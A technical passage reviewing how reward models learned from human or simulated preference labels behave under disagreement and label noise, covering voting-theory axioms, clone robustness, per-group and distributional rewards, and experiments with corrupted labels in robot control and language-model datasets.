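In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated rewards from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and calculated Borda rankings of the answer options under different sampling distributions. For 306 of the 1,519 questions, some change from uniform sampling altered the ranking, and for 136 it altered the top answer. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The calculations use survey answers and an assumed model of choice, so they show how sensitive Borda rankings are to sampling when opinions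 are realistic, but not how often deployed reward models rank answers wrongly.

Sampling can become uneven unintentionally, because language models often produce several similar responses to a prompt. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and X, and 55% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to X and 68% prefer B to X. A's win total is 1.15 (0.55 + 0.60) and B's is 1.13 (0.45 + 0.68), so A ranks first. Adding a near copy of X with the same results raises A's total to 1.75 and B's to 1.81, so B ranks first.

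Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that regularised maximum likelihood is not robust to near copies of this kind. Their weighted version counts a response for less when it resembles others. If X and its copy each count for half, the totals return to 1.15 and 1.13. When they approximated both methods with neural networks, near copies changed the standard estimate significantly more than the weighted one.

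Weighting doesn't help when everyone can see that the copy is worse. In the first example, C might be B with a small added flaw. A beats B by 55 to 45 without C, but adding C puts B first, even if B and C count for half each.

### Unanimous and majority preferences

Voting theorists assess a rule by conditions its results should satisfy. Pareto optimality requires that if every judge prefers one item to another, the preferred item gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards follow that ranking.

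In the example with A, B and C, the Bradley-Terry fit meets the first condition because B scores above C, but it fails the second because it doesn't reproduce the majority's ranking of A, B, C. Free rewards always meet the Pareto condition if each judge has a consistent ranking and the fit uses equally many comparisons of every pair. If everyone prefers one item to another, the preferred item wins at least as often as the other against any third item, so it has more wins in total and gets a higher reward.

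Linear rewards don't have even this guarantee. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that linear rewards can fail both conditions under a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss and the margin rule. The class excludes losses that are already at their minimum at a tie, such as the clipped error without a margin.

That proof uses six responses, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough. In the following example, 60% of judges score a response as its first feature plus three times its second. The other 40% care only about having less of the first feature. Every judge compares every pair of responses.

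| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the Bradley-Terry fit, with weights of 0.19 and 0.13, ranks C above D. The fit also fails majority consistency, because a linear reward can produce the 60% majority's ranking of A, B, D, C, and the fit does not.

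The groups disagree on every pair except C and D. Those contradictions keep the weights finite, and the comparisons with long difference vectors mostly determine the direction of the weights. The difference vector between C and D is about a hundredth as long as the one between A and B, so even unanimous labels on C and D have almost no effect. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limited size of the weights as a budget, largely used up by comparisons that are common or have long difference vectors. They show that a single consistent judge can produce the same failure if the developer fixes the length of θ.

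The reversal in the example is a reward gap of only 0.001, which barely changes a policy. If D were ten times as far from C in the same direction, the fit would rank the two correctly. The theorem shows that the failure can happen, but not that it is common or large.

Fitting only the majority's choice on each pair, regardless of how many judges made it, restores majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on majority choices can guarantee Pareto optimality. They propose a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response that beats the most others by majority, among those that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule relies on each judge's own ranking being linear in the features.

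#### Why polynomial rewards don't fix this

A richer reward may still be unable to fit both the disputed and the unanimous pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can fail both conditions. In their construction, two thirds of the judges want more of a feature x, and one third want more of a feature y. Among most of the responses, more x always comes with a larger loss of y. The reward −x − y therefore ranks those responses as the majority does, even though it decreases as either feature increases.

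They choose the positions so that −x − y matches the rewards an unrestricted fit would give, and use enough responses that no other polynomial of that degree does. Then they add one response with slightly more x and y than an existing one. Both groups prefer the new response to the existing one, but the fitted reward stays close to −x − y and scores the new one lower. With quadratic rewards, this failure occurs with eight responses, including the added one. A higher-degree polynomial could avoid the failure on that dataset, but a larger dataset would produce it again at the higher degree.

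The Pareto failure extends to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, under suitable limits on their parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it also extends to deeper networks and transformers.

Better coverage helps more. For linear rewards, Pareto optimality provably holds if at least two judges differ and the difference vectors have equal length and point in all directions equally often. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling the vectors, but evening out the directions may require reweighting or new comparisons.

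Majority consistency can still fail under these ideal conditions, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable. With two groups, it requires the reward to switch entirely from one group's view to the other's when the second group becomes the majority. R3M has the same kind of jump near an even split. The Pareto condition is harder to object to, but it rarely applies when hundreds of judges compare a pair, because they seldom all agree. It matters more in Hollender and Kraiczy's setting, where the "voters" are a few written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

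### A slack for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues start from the conditions and measure how far a linear reward has to bend to meet them. They give each response c its own slack, so that its reward is

r(c) = θ·φ(c) + ε_c.

Their linear program minimises the sum of the absolute slacks, subject to a reward gap of at least η on every majority choice it keeps. Each weight in θ must lie between −1 and 1. Without these bounds, scaling up θ could meet any margin wherever the linear ranking is already right, and the slacks would have no fixed scale.

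To break cycles among the majority choices, the method sorts the responses by how many others beat them and drops the choices that contradict this order. This never drops a unanimous choice. If every judge prefers A to B, any response that beats A by majority also beats B. Since A beats B too, A has fewer defeats than B.

Suppose again that three responses A, B and C have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and that every judge ranks them B, C, A. No linear reward gives this order. With η = 0.01, the optimal solution is θ = 0.005 with a slack of 0.015 on B. The rewards are then 0 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.01 for C, which matches the judges' ranking. Without the slack, the reward for B falls to 0.005 and C ranks first.

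#### Why the slack can't be deployed

Each slack belongs to one response in the dataset, so a new response doesn't have one. Policy training mostly involves scoring responses that no judge has seen, and for those only θ·φ is available. A developer could train a second model to predict the slack from the text, but that would just be a more flexible reward function, and it would raise the same questions about which labels it follows and how well it generalises.

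The θ that minimises slack does not always give the best linear ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues describe one judge who ranks four responses with features −1, −2, 60 and −3, from best to worst. Minimising slack gives a small negative θ, which reverses four of the six pairs, whereas a positive θ reverses only two.

They therefore add a second term to the objective, which becomes

Σ |ε_c| + λ Σ max(0, η − θ·d_n),

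where the second sum runs over the majority choices the program keeps. This term is the margin rule applied to majority choices, with a margin of η. In the four-response example, λ = 30 turns θ positive and raises the total slack from 3.03 to 4.95. Counting reversed pairs directly would match the goal better, but it requires an integer program, which is much slower to solve on large datasets.

#### What the slack bounds mean

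With λ = 0 and m responses, the total slack never exceeds η⌊m²/4⌋, because setting θ to zero and spacing the slacks η apart in the required order satisfies every constraint within that total. Some datasets require at least half this amount because their responses have nearly identical features and θ can't separate them. The bound shrinks with η, so a small total slack may only mean that the developer chose a small margin.

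Raising λ puts less emphasis on reducing slack and more on correcting the linear part. No matter how large λ is, the total slack stays below (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where d is the number of features and Δ is the largest distance between the features of two compared responses.

#### The deliberation data

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data from a Google DeepMind study in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions and represented each of the 2,000 statements by 768 features. Without its slack, the reward reversed 1.39% of the retained majority choices, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley-Terry fit. The paper reports this difference of 16.12 percentage points as 16.12%.

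The gain shrinks when they compress the features:

| Features | All retained choices reversed: Bradley-Terry | All retained choices reversed: linear program | Unanimous choices reversed: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous choices reversed: linear program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 250 | 23.91% | 20.60% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
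| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |

The linear program reverses more unanimous choices than the Bradley-Terry fit does at every reduced size. It treats a 3 to 2 majority the same as a 5 to 0 one, whereas maximum likelihood gives unanimous pairs more influence.

The 1.39% was also measured on the same pairs used to fit θ. Four statements give only three independent differences, so the program fitted 768 weights to 1,500 independent differences, and some of the gain may be memorisation. The comparison also favours the linear program because the test counts majority choices, which only the program fits directly. Testing on new questions would show whether the improvement carries over to unseen responses.

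### Alternatives to a single reward

#### A distribution over rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of rewards instead of one number. The model predicts a choice by drawing a reward for each response and choosing the response with the higher one. It can reproduce the 55–45 example exactly if B always has a reward of 2, C always has a reward of 1, and A has a reward of 3 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. No single reward per response can match all three shares.

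The spread shows that A is the disputed response, but not what A's average value is, because any number above 2 would fit as well as 3. A cautious developer can train the policy on a low quantile of each distribution, which here selects B.

They tested this on a dataset in which half the labels record which response is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. The share of variation explained by the response was 0.53 on the combined data, against 0.89 and 0.77 on the two halves, so the method detected the hidden context without access to the instructions behind each label. They then compared safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking responses by the 1% quantile of one distributional model reduced this to 13.4%, and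 accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

#### A reward for each group

If developers know who gave each label, they can fit a reward for each group or person. They can then train a policy on each reward and serve each user the matching one, or average the rewards and train a single policy. Shirali and colleagues favour the average when there has to be a single policy, and prove that anonymous labels are not enough to learn even how the average reward ranks responses.

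They also give a way to learn the average when a member of every group labels each pair. Let Δ_u be group u's reward gap between A and B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that group u picks A are exp(Δ_u). If the groups choose independently, the odds that they all pick A rather than all pick B are the product of these odds, so when the groups agree, they agree on A with probability σ(Σ Δ_u). A Bradley-Terry fit to only the unanimous labels therefore recovers the sum of the groups' gaps, which is the average gap multiplied by the number of groups.

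This approach discards every contradictory label. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this kind that trains a policy directly must discard them to find the right answer with unlimited data. The approach also depends on judges sometimes departing from their group's usual choice. In the 55–45 example they never do, so A and B never get a unanimous label.

One test used Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous labels ordered 93.9% of test pairs the same way as the groups' average reward, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. But each unanimous label required redrawing the three groups' choices until all agreed, which took several labels per pair instead of one.

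Fitting a separate reward for each group uses all the labels but can put the groups' rewards on different scales. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a reward gap from how consistently people choose. Suppose 55% of people prefer A and mislabel 10% of the time, while the other 45% prefer B and mislabel 1% of the time. The fitted gap is 2.20 in favour of A for the first group and 4.60 in favour of B for the second. The average weighted by group size favours B by 0.86, only because B's supporters label more carefully.

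#### A policy that wins pairwise votes

A third approach drops rewards and looks for a policy that does as well as possible against the strongest competing policy. Such a policy is called a minimax winner, and no other policy can beat it by majority. One always exists if the policy may choose at random. Hollender and Kraiczy note that Nash learning from human feedback aims for this solution, and that it matches Peter Fishburn's maximal lotteries, a voting rule from 1984.

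In the 55–45 example, the minimax winner is A regardless of how often judges compare each pair, as long as there are enough labels to identify each majority. The approach is most useful for cycles. In the earlier cycle, nine in ten judgments favored A over B, B over C, and C over A. Maximum likelihood gives a constant reward there, which allows a policy that always chooses A and so loses to C 90% of the time. The minimax policy picks each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any rival.

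The drawback is that the size of a majority often makes no difference. A response that 51% of people prefer to every alternative gets all the probability, even if the other 49% find it unacceptable.

### Reasons to keep one reward

Some disagreement does not harm the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's value, then under mild conditions the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average value. This covers judges who share a view but apply it imprecisely. When the disagreement depends on the response, as with the Pell Grant, the fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by average value.

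A developer may also be unable to use several rewards. Shirali and colleagues point out that a deployed system often can't tell which group a user belongs to, and that accuracy or safety may matter more than individual taste. Separate rewards also leave fewer labels for each group's reward and require more training and storage.

The compromise Borda count selects is also sometimes reasonable. In the 55–45 example, every judge ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. A developer who wants to avoid giving people the response they like least might choose B on purpose. Shirali and colleagues give a case where the same tendency is harder to defend. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative and rank first, although their average value is 1,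 compared with 1.33 for each of the others.

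## Experiments in simulated control tasks

In a simulator, researchers can define the true reward, use it to generate labels, corrupt some of those labels, and measure how much true reward the trained policy receives. Most of these experiments score the policy rather than the fitted reward, so a degenerate reward appears only as a low return, which poor policy training can also cause.

### Simulated judges

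Many experiments take their judges from *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning on simulated robots. The judges compare segments (short stretches of a trajectory). An oracle always prefers the segment with the higher total reward, and *RIME* (2024) defines the other judges by how they depart from it. A mistake judge flips the oracle's label with probability ε, and a myopic judge gives more weight to the end of each segment. An equal judge declares a tie when the totals are close, and a skip judge declines to compare segments with low totals. A stochastic judge follows the Bradley-Terry model.

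The stochastic judge and the mistake judge can each give opposite labels to the same pair, but only the mistake judge violates the Bradley-Terry model, because it errs as often on easy comparisons as on hard ones. According to *Residual Reward Models* (2025), no reward function can explain the mistake judge's labels.

A myopic judge always gives the same answer to the same question, but summing rewards over all the steps in a segment may not be able to reproduce that judge's answers. Suppose one segment earns 1 and then 0, and another earns 0 and then 0.5. A judge who multiplies the earlier reward by 0.3 compares 0.3 with 0.5 and prefers the second segment, although its total is lower.

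*B-Pref* tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, two methods that fit a Bradley-Terry reward. Both learned efficiently from correct labels but often performed poorly with the mistake and stochastic judges. On harder tasks, such as controlling a four-legged robot, the equal and skip judges were more useful than the oracle. This may be because the oracle labels near-ties as firmly as obvious pairs, so maximum likelihood keeps widening the reward gap in both cases.

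### The linear program and a judge who never errs

Kim and colleagues tested their tolerance set on small decision problems with ten states and two actions. The true reward was 1.0 for the first action and 0.9 for the second in every state, so the best policy always took the first. They ran 200 experiments for each sample size, drawing new transition probabilities each time. They scored each fitted reward by comparing how often its optimal policy and the truly optimal policy took each action in each state. The error ranges from 0, for identical behaviour, to 2.

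With only preference data, the linear program's error fell quickly as the number of comparisons grew. The error of pessimistic maximum likelihood, the method of Zhu and colleagues, fell more slowly.

The judge always preferred the trajectory with the higher return, so the labels in this test did not conflict. The program used a tolerance of −0.01, which leaves no solution once labels conflict.

The choice of rewards also made a perfect judge, who always picks the better trajectory, unusually informative. Two trajectories of 20 random actions typically differ in return by only about 0.2, so a judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model under the true reward would pick the better one only about 54% of the time.

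Kim and colleagues did use such a judge in the runs that combined demonstrations with preferences, so about 46% of those labels contradicted the true reward. Sixty coin-toss labels on 20 unknown rewards conflict more than 99% of the time, according to Cover's counting formula. These runs used a positive tolerance of 0.01/√N, where N is the number of trajectories, so the constraints always had a solution. Adding the labels gave better results than using demonstrations alone. This is some evidence that the tolerance set can handle conflicting labels, but the demonstrations also helped determine the reward, and Kim and colleagues did not test the preference-only program on the noisy labels.

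Graded labels helped more than plain ones in the combined runs. However, the simulation drew each grade from between zero and a fifth of the true difference in return, so a graded label never favoured the worse trajectory. Graded labels may have helped more partly because they contained no such errors.

### R3M with three kinds of corrupted labels

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M, which gives each label its own penalised shift, on three simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. They compared it with ordinary maximum likelihood, using ten random seeds and three kinds of noise:

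- Random noise follows the Bradley-Terry model after dividing every true reward gap by a temperature τ of 1, 2 or 3.
- Short-sighted noise comes from a myopic judge of 16-step segments, who discounts earlier steps by a factor γ of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3.
- The last kind flips the clearest pairs. In each batch of 64 comparisons, it reverses the 4, 8 or 16 with the largest true difference in reward.

In the tests with random noise and with flips of clear pairs, each segment was a single step. The table gives each return as a fraction of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, with maximum likelihood first and R3M second.

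| Noise | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, τ = 1 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.69 |
| Random, τ = 3 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.36 / 0.65 |
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.7 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.16 / 0.38 |
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.3 | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| Clearest 6.25% flipped | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Clearest 25% flipped | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

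R3M had the higher average return in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot, noise type and noise level. The exception was HalfCheetah with 6.25% of labels flipped. R3M's largest gain was on Hopper under the strongest random noise, where the return rose from 0.36 to 0.65.

Most of the individual differences are small compared with the variation between runs. If the reported standard deviations describe the ten seeds, the difference is more than twice its standard error in only five of the 27 cases. On Hopper, maximum likelihood did better as the judge became more short-sighted, although this noise should have made it do worse.

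The tuning also favoured R3M. Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings for both methods by the true return of the resulting policy, which a developer with only human labels would not have. R3M had an extra setting, λ, with nine candidate values, so it had more chances to score well by luck even if λ had no effect. They do report that values of λ near the chosen one also beat maximum likelihood in the case they checked.

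R3M gained most under random noise, which is a little surprising because the Bradley-Terry model fits those labels exactly, so maximum likelihood loses precision but has no systematic error to correct. On Hopper at τ = 3, the chosen λ was 0.1, which shifts every label whose reward gap is below log 9, or 2.20, and gives them all the same weight in the gradient. At that setting R3M behaves more like the unclipped average error, with a limit on how much agreement with a label can lower the loss, and is probably not picking out a few bad labels.

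#### Why flipping the clearest pairs ruins both methods

Randomly flipping 25% of the labels would halve the expected sum of the difference vectors and leave its direction unchanged. Flipping the clearest 25% is far more harmful because each flip subtracts a pair's contribution instead of adding it, and these pairs contribute most to the sum in the direction of the true reward.

If the difference vectors are normally distributed and the unflipped labels are all correct, flipping the labels on the clearest 6.25% of comparisons leaves 65% of the vectors' sum, and flipping 12.5% leaves 38%. At about 24%, the vectors cancel and a linear maximum likelihood fit returns a reward of zero. The robots' data may not be normally distributed, and their reward models were neural networks, but the calculation is consistent with the collapse at 25%.

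This cancellation also affects R3M, because its training starts from the same sum. The method can identify outlier labels only when most of the evidence already supports the correct preferences.

### When errors depend on the comparison

Flipping the clearest pairs is an extreme case, since people more often make mistakes on pairs that look alike. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) varied which labels were wrong while keeping the share of flipped labels fixed. They trained three simulated robots with *RIME*, a method that tries to detect and correct wrong labels, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the final return on HalfCheetah.

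| Which labels are wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar trajectories | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs the learned reward scores almost equally | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Pairs that combine both properties | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Labeling errors on similar trajectories did roughly as much harm as random errors on HalfCheetah. They did less harm on a walking robot, where the return at a 40% error rate was 360, compared with 120 for random errors. Li and colleagues explain that similar trajectories earn similar rewards, so ranking them wrongly does little harm.

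Label errors on pairs of trajectories with nearly equal learned rewards can be much worse than random errors. The true rewards of such a pair may be very different, especially early in training, and a wrong label then introduces a large error into the reward model. The effect varied by robot. On the walking robot, these errors were no worse than random ones until the flip rate reached 40%, and even then the difference was small. Standard deviations were often above 100, so only the largest differences mean much.

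Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to label pairs of images. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole, the smallest model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs, yet the policy reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. At that rate, random flips multiply the number of labels needed for a given precision by about 140. The model erred mostly on pairs of similar images, so the more important comparisons were largely correct.

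The advantage disappeared with better judges. A larger model mislabelled 7% of pairs, but the policy trained on its labels scored −158, compared with −22 when 7% of labels were flipped at random. Li and colleagues ran the larger models with a single seed, so this difference may be due to chance. In a harder task, pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm, no policy succeeded with either kind of error.

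#### Extra information about the judges or the task

Knowing who gave each label can help. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) simulated four experts on a task in which a robot opens a door, and made one of them systematically prefer the worse option. Pooling their labels without identifying the experts is equivalent to a flip rate of 25%, which limits the fitted reward gap on any pair to log 3, or 1.10. The paper's method learns a trust weight for each expert. It gave the adversarial expert a negative weight, which reversed those labels, and kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. It also performed well when the fourth expert answered at random, equivalent to a pooled flip rate of 12.5%.

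*TREND* (2025) adds one to three demonstrations per task and selects which preference labels to trust. On three robot-arm tasks, its policies succeeded more than 80% of the time with 40% of labels wrong. The label selection seems to matter, because PEBBLE and RIME did worse at every noise level with the same demonstrations.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

The experiments so far treat a contradiction between a label and a reward as a possible error in the label. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead assumes that the reward is wrong. It starts with a hand-written reward that produces bad behaviour when a policy maximises it, and uses preference labels to find the errors in that reward.

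Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) adds a learned correction to the written reward. It fits the sum to the preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model and applies two penalties to the correction. PBRR penalises corrections to both trajectories when the written reward agrees with the label, but only to the preferred trajectory when the written reward contradicts it.

Suppose the written reward gives 3 to the preferred trajectory and 5 to the rejected one. Raising the first by 4 or lowering the second by 4 would put the preferred trajectory ahead by 2, but the penalty favours lowering the second because, according to the paper, written rewards usually go wrong by overvaluing something. Both penalties weaken as more pairs agree with the written reward, so the labels can eventually override this assumption.

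The paper tested PBRR on four tasks with known failures:

| Task | What the written reward gets wrong | Labels per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Rewarding average speed leads automated cars to block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Giving insulin | Cutting treatment costs takes priority over the patient's health | 1,521 |
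| Setting pandemic restrictions | The reward ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

In each round, PBRR trained a policy on the current reward and compared its trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy. The simulated judge's preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model under the true reward. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the two penalties, as in *Residual Reward Models*.

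The main results used three seeds, and a later check used nine. In every task except traffic, PBRR significantly outperformed each alternative in at least one round. No alternative significantly outperformed PBRR after the first round of labels. Removing PBRR's two penalties made the results less stable and lowered the return in all four tasks.

Learning from scratch could fail without producing a degenerate reward. In the tomato task, after 1,800 labels, the fitted reward counted every visit to a tomato, whereas the true reward counted only the first. The policy learned to stay at one tomato. Trajectories that visited more tomatoes had been labelled as better, which was consistent with both rewards.

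PBRR depends on the labels being more reliable than the written reward. If the written reward ranks a pair correctly and the label is wrong, PBRR tends to lower the reward of the better trajectory. In the tomato task, raising the judge's temperature from 1 to 1.1 made no difference, but doubling it reduced performance. PBRR also failed to reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random neural network, because there was no useful reward to repair.

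### How far simulated judges resemble people

In simulation, researchers can isolate the effect of labelling mistakes by changing only the fraction of labels that are flipped. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% among its human labellers, then added mistakes to synthetic labels. At those rates, mistakes had little effect in most games but significantly harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the difference between policies trained on human labels and those trained on synthetic labels.

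When a simulated judge labels according to a single true reward, any label that contradicts that reward is an error. Methods that discard or reverse such labels therefore look better than they would if a minority of judges had different preferences. Some simulations include users with different preferences. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, gives simulated users their own reward weights before adding noise like B-Pref's.

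People also consider things that the scripted reward leaves out. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared human and scripted labels and found that they often disagreed. In a maze task, the human took into account which way the simulated ant was heading, which the scripted labels did not reflect. The human was right, so it would have been a mistake to count those labels as errors.

Using scripted judges instead of people can make a method look better or worse. In the same paper, some methods did better with scripted judges on easy tasks. By contrast, *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one method performed significantly worse when scripted labels replaced human ones.

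The length of the behaviour being compared also affects how realistic the labels are. Knox and colleagues found that people's choices between short segments follow regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of optimal behaviour, more closely than total reward. The PBRR experiments therefore used whole trajectories in three of the four tasks and long segments, each a third of a trajectory, in the insulin task, on the grounds that total reward models human choice better at these lengths. However, each label then covers hundreds or thousands of steps and gives little indication of which ones mattered.

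## Reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels

In theory, random flips shrink reward gaps without reversing them, but a language model trained on one label per pair might memorise the flipped labels. Several researchers have tested this by corrupting a known share of the labels and checking the trained model on clean comparisons. They found that the gaps shrink and that rankings stay fairly accurate until the flip rate gets close to one half. How much the flips harm the final language model depends on how developers use the reward.

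### Gaps shrink faster than accuracy falls

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot responses. Wu then fitted Bradley-Terry rewards with two language models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, using five random seeds for the smaller model and three for the larger. Each training run made one pass through the data. The test set was 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

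The mean reward gap on the test pairs fell steadily as the flip rate rose. On Wu's fitted curve, the gap halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the preferred response gets the higher reward, changed much less. The smaller model stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30% and fell to chance only at 50%.

Much of the accuracy loss is what we would expect from a smaller dataset. Independently flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the number needed for a given precision by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², so 160,800 labels with 30% flipped give about the same precision as 26,000 unflipped ones. The table applies this conversion to Wu's results for the smaller model.

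| Flip rate | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Equivalent number of unflipped labels | Points lost per halving of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 | 103,000 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 58,000 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26,000 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0 | – |

A loss of 1.4 to 1.7 points per halving is unremarkable. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite a gain of 1.1% per doubling for an older summarisation dataset. Among the four datasets they studied, they measured gains of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling on the one that benefited most from extra labels.

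The gaps fit the theory less well. Under the shrinkage formula for random flips, a very small gap halves at a flip rate of 25%, a gap of 2 at about 20%, and a gap of 4 at about 10%. The smaller model's halving rate of 16.3% corresponds to a gap of about 2.7, which seems large for a model that gets only about 67% of test pairs right without added flips. The larger model's rate of 32.6% is higher than the formula allows for any single pair. One pass of training may have stopped well short of the maximum likelihood estimate. The mean gap also includes pairs with negative gaps, which raise it as they shrink toward zero.

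Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF labels were already wrong before any were deliberately flipped. If the existing noise is 15% and random, adding 30% flips brings the total to 36%. The test labels would also be 15% wrong, so the measured drop in accuracy would understate the true one. A measured drop of 4.5 points would be about 6.4 points against correct labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a higher noise rate of 39%. That can't all be independent random error, because even a perfect model would then match only 61% of the test labels, and Wu's smaller model matched about 67%.

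#### Lost confidence, with some reshuffling

Wu's models mostly lost confidence rather than learning reversed preferences. The share of test pairs they predicted correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with no labels flipped to almost zero with 50% flipped, while high-confidence wrong predictions did not become more common. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, and there is no sign of widespread memorisation after a single training pass.

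Some rankings changed even though accuracy stayed stable. At a flip rate of 10%, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained without flips. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. At 30%, the rankings differed on 20.4% of pairs. Some of these changes would probably occur between two runs on identical labels.

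Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on four datasets, which they describe as extremely noise invariant, with base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lower figure overstates how much the models retained, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If the best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%, or about a quarter of the original advantage over chance.

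That lowest figure came from Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF. A chat-tuned model of the same size kept 93%, and a model with 350 million parameters kept 89%. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, but these results show no simple relationship with size.

Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards one half as the flip rate rose. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, this brought the predictions closer to the actual frequencies, and the calibration error fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 at 30%. The original model must have been overconfident, because the same shift would have made a well-calibrated model underconfident. Its reward gaps were too large, and the flips partly corrected them.

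### Replacing labels and flipping them

A corruption rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the labels were corrupted. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). They replaced some labels with a random draw from the seven levels. If the original label expressed a preference, the replacement reverses it with probability 3/7, keeps the same direction with probability 3/7, and is a tie with probability 1/7.

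On average, a replaced label carries no information, while a flipped label is evidence for the wrong answer. Replacing a share q of the labels multiplies the average signal by 1 − q, and flipping a share ε multiplies it by 1 − 2ε, so replacing half the labels is comparable to flipping a quarter of them. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks of response pairs with a known better answer.

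| Labels replaced at random | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

On this reading, the results agree with Wu's, with performance falling slowly at first and collapsing only when no signal is left. Small differences in the table mean little. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead moved labels up or down by one level, RewardBench accuracy was 0.808 with 75% of labels moved and 0.846 with all moved. More noise should not improve accuracy, so variation between runs is probably about as large as the drop from 0.843 to 0.804.

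One-level shifts do little harm because they almost never change which response is preferred. At worst, a slight preference becomes a tie or a tie becomes a slight preference. The fitting method also estimates the boundaries between levels, which lets it correct for some of the error.

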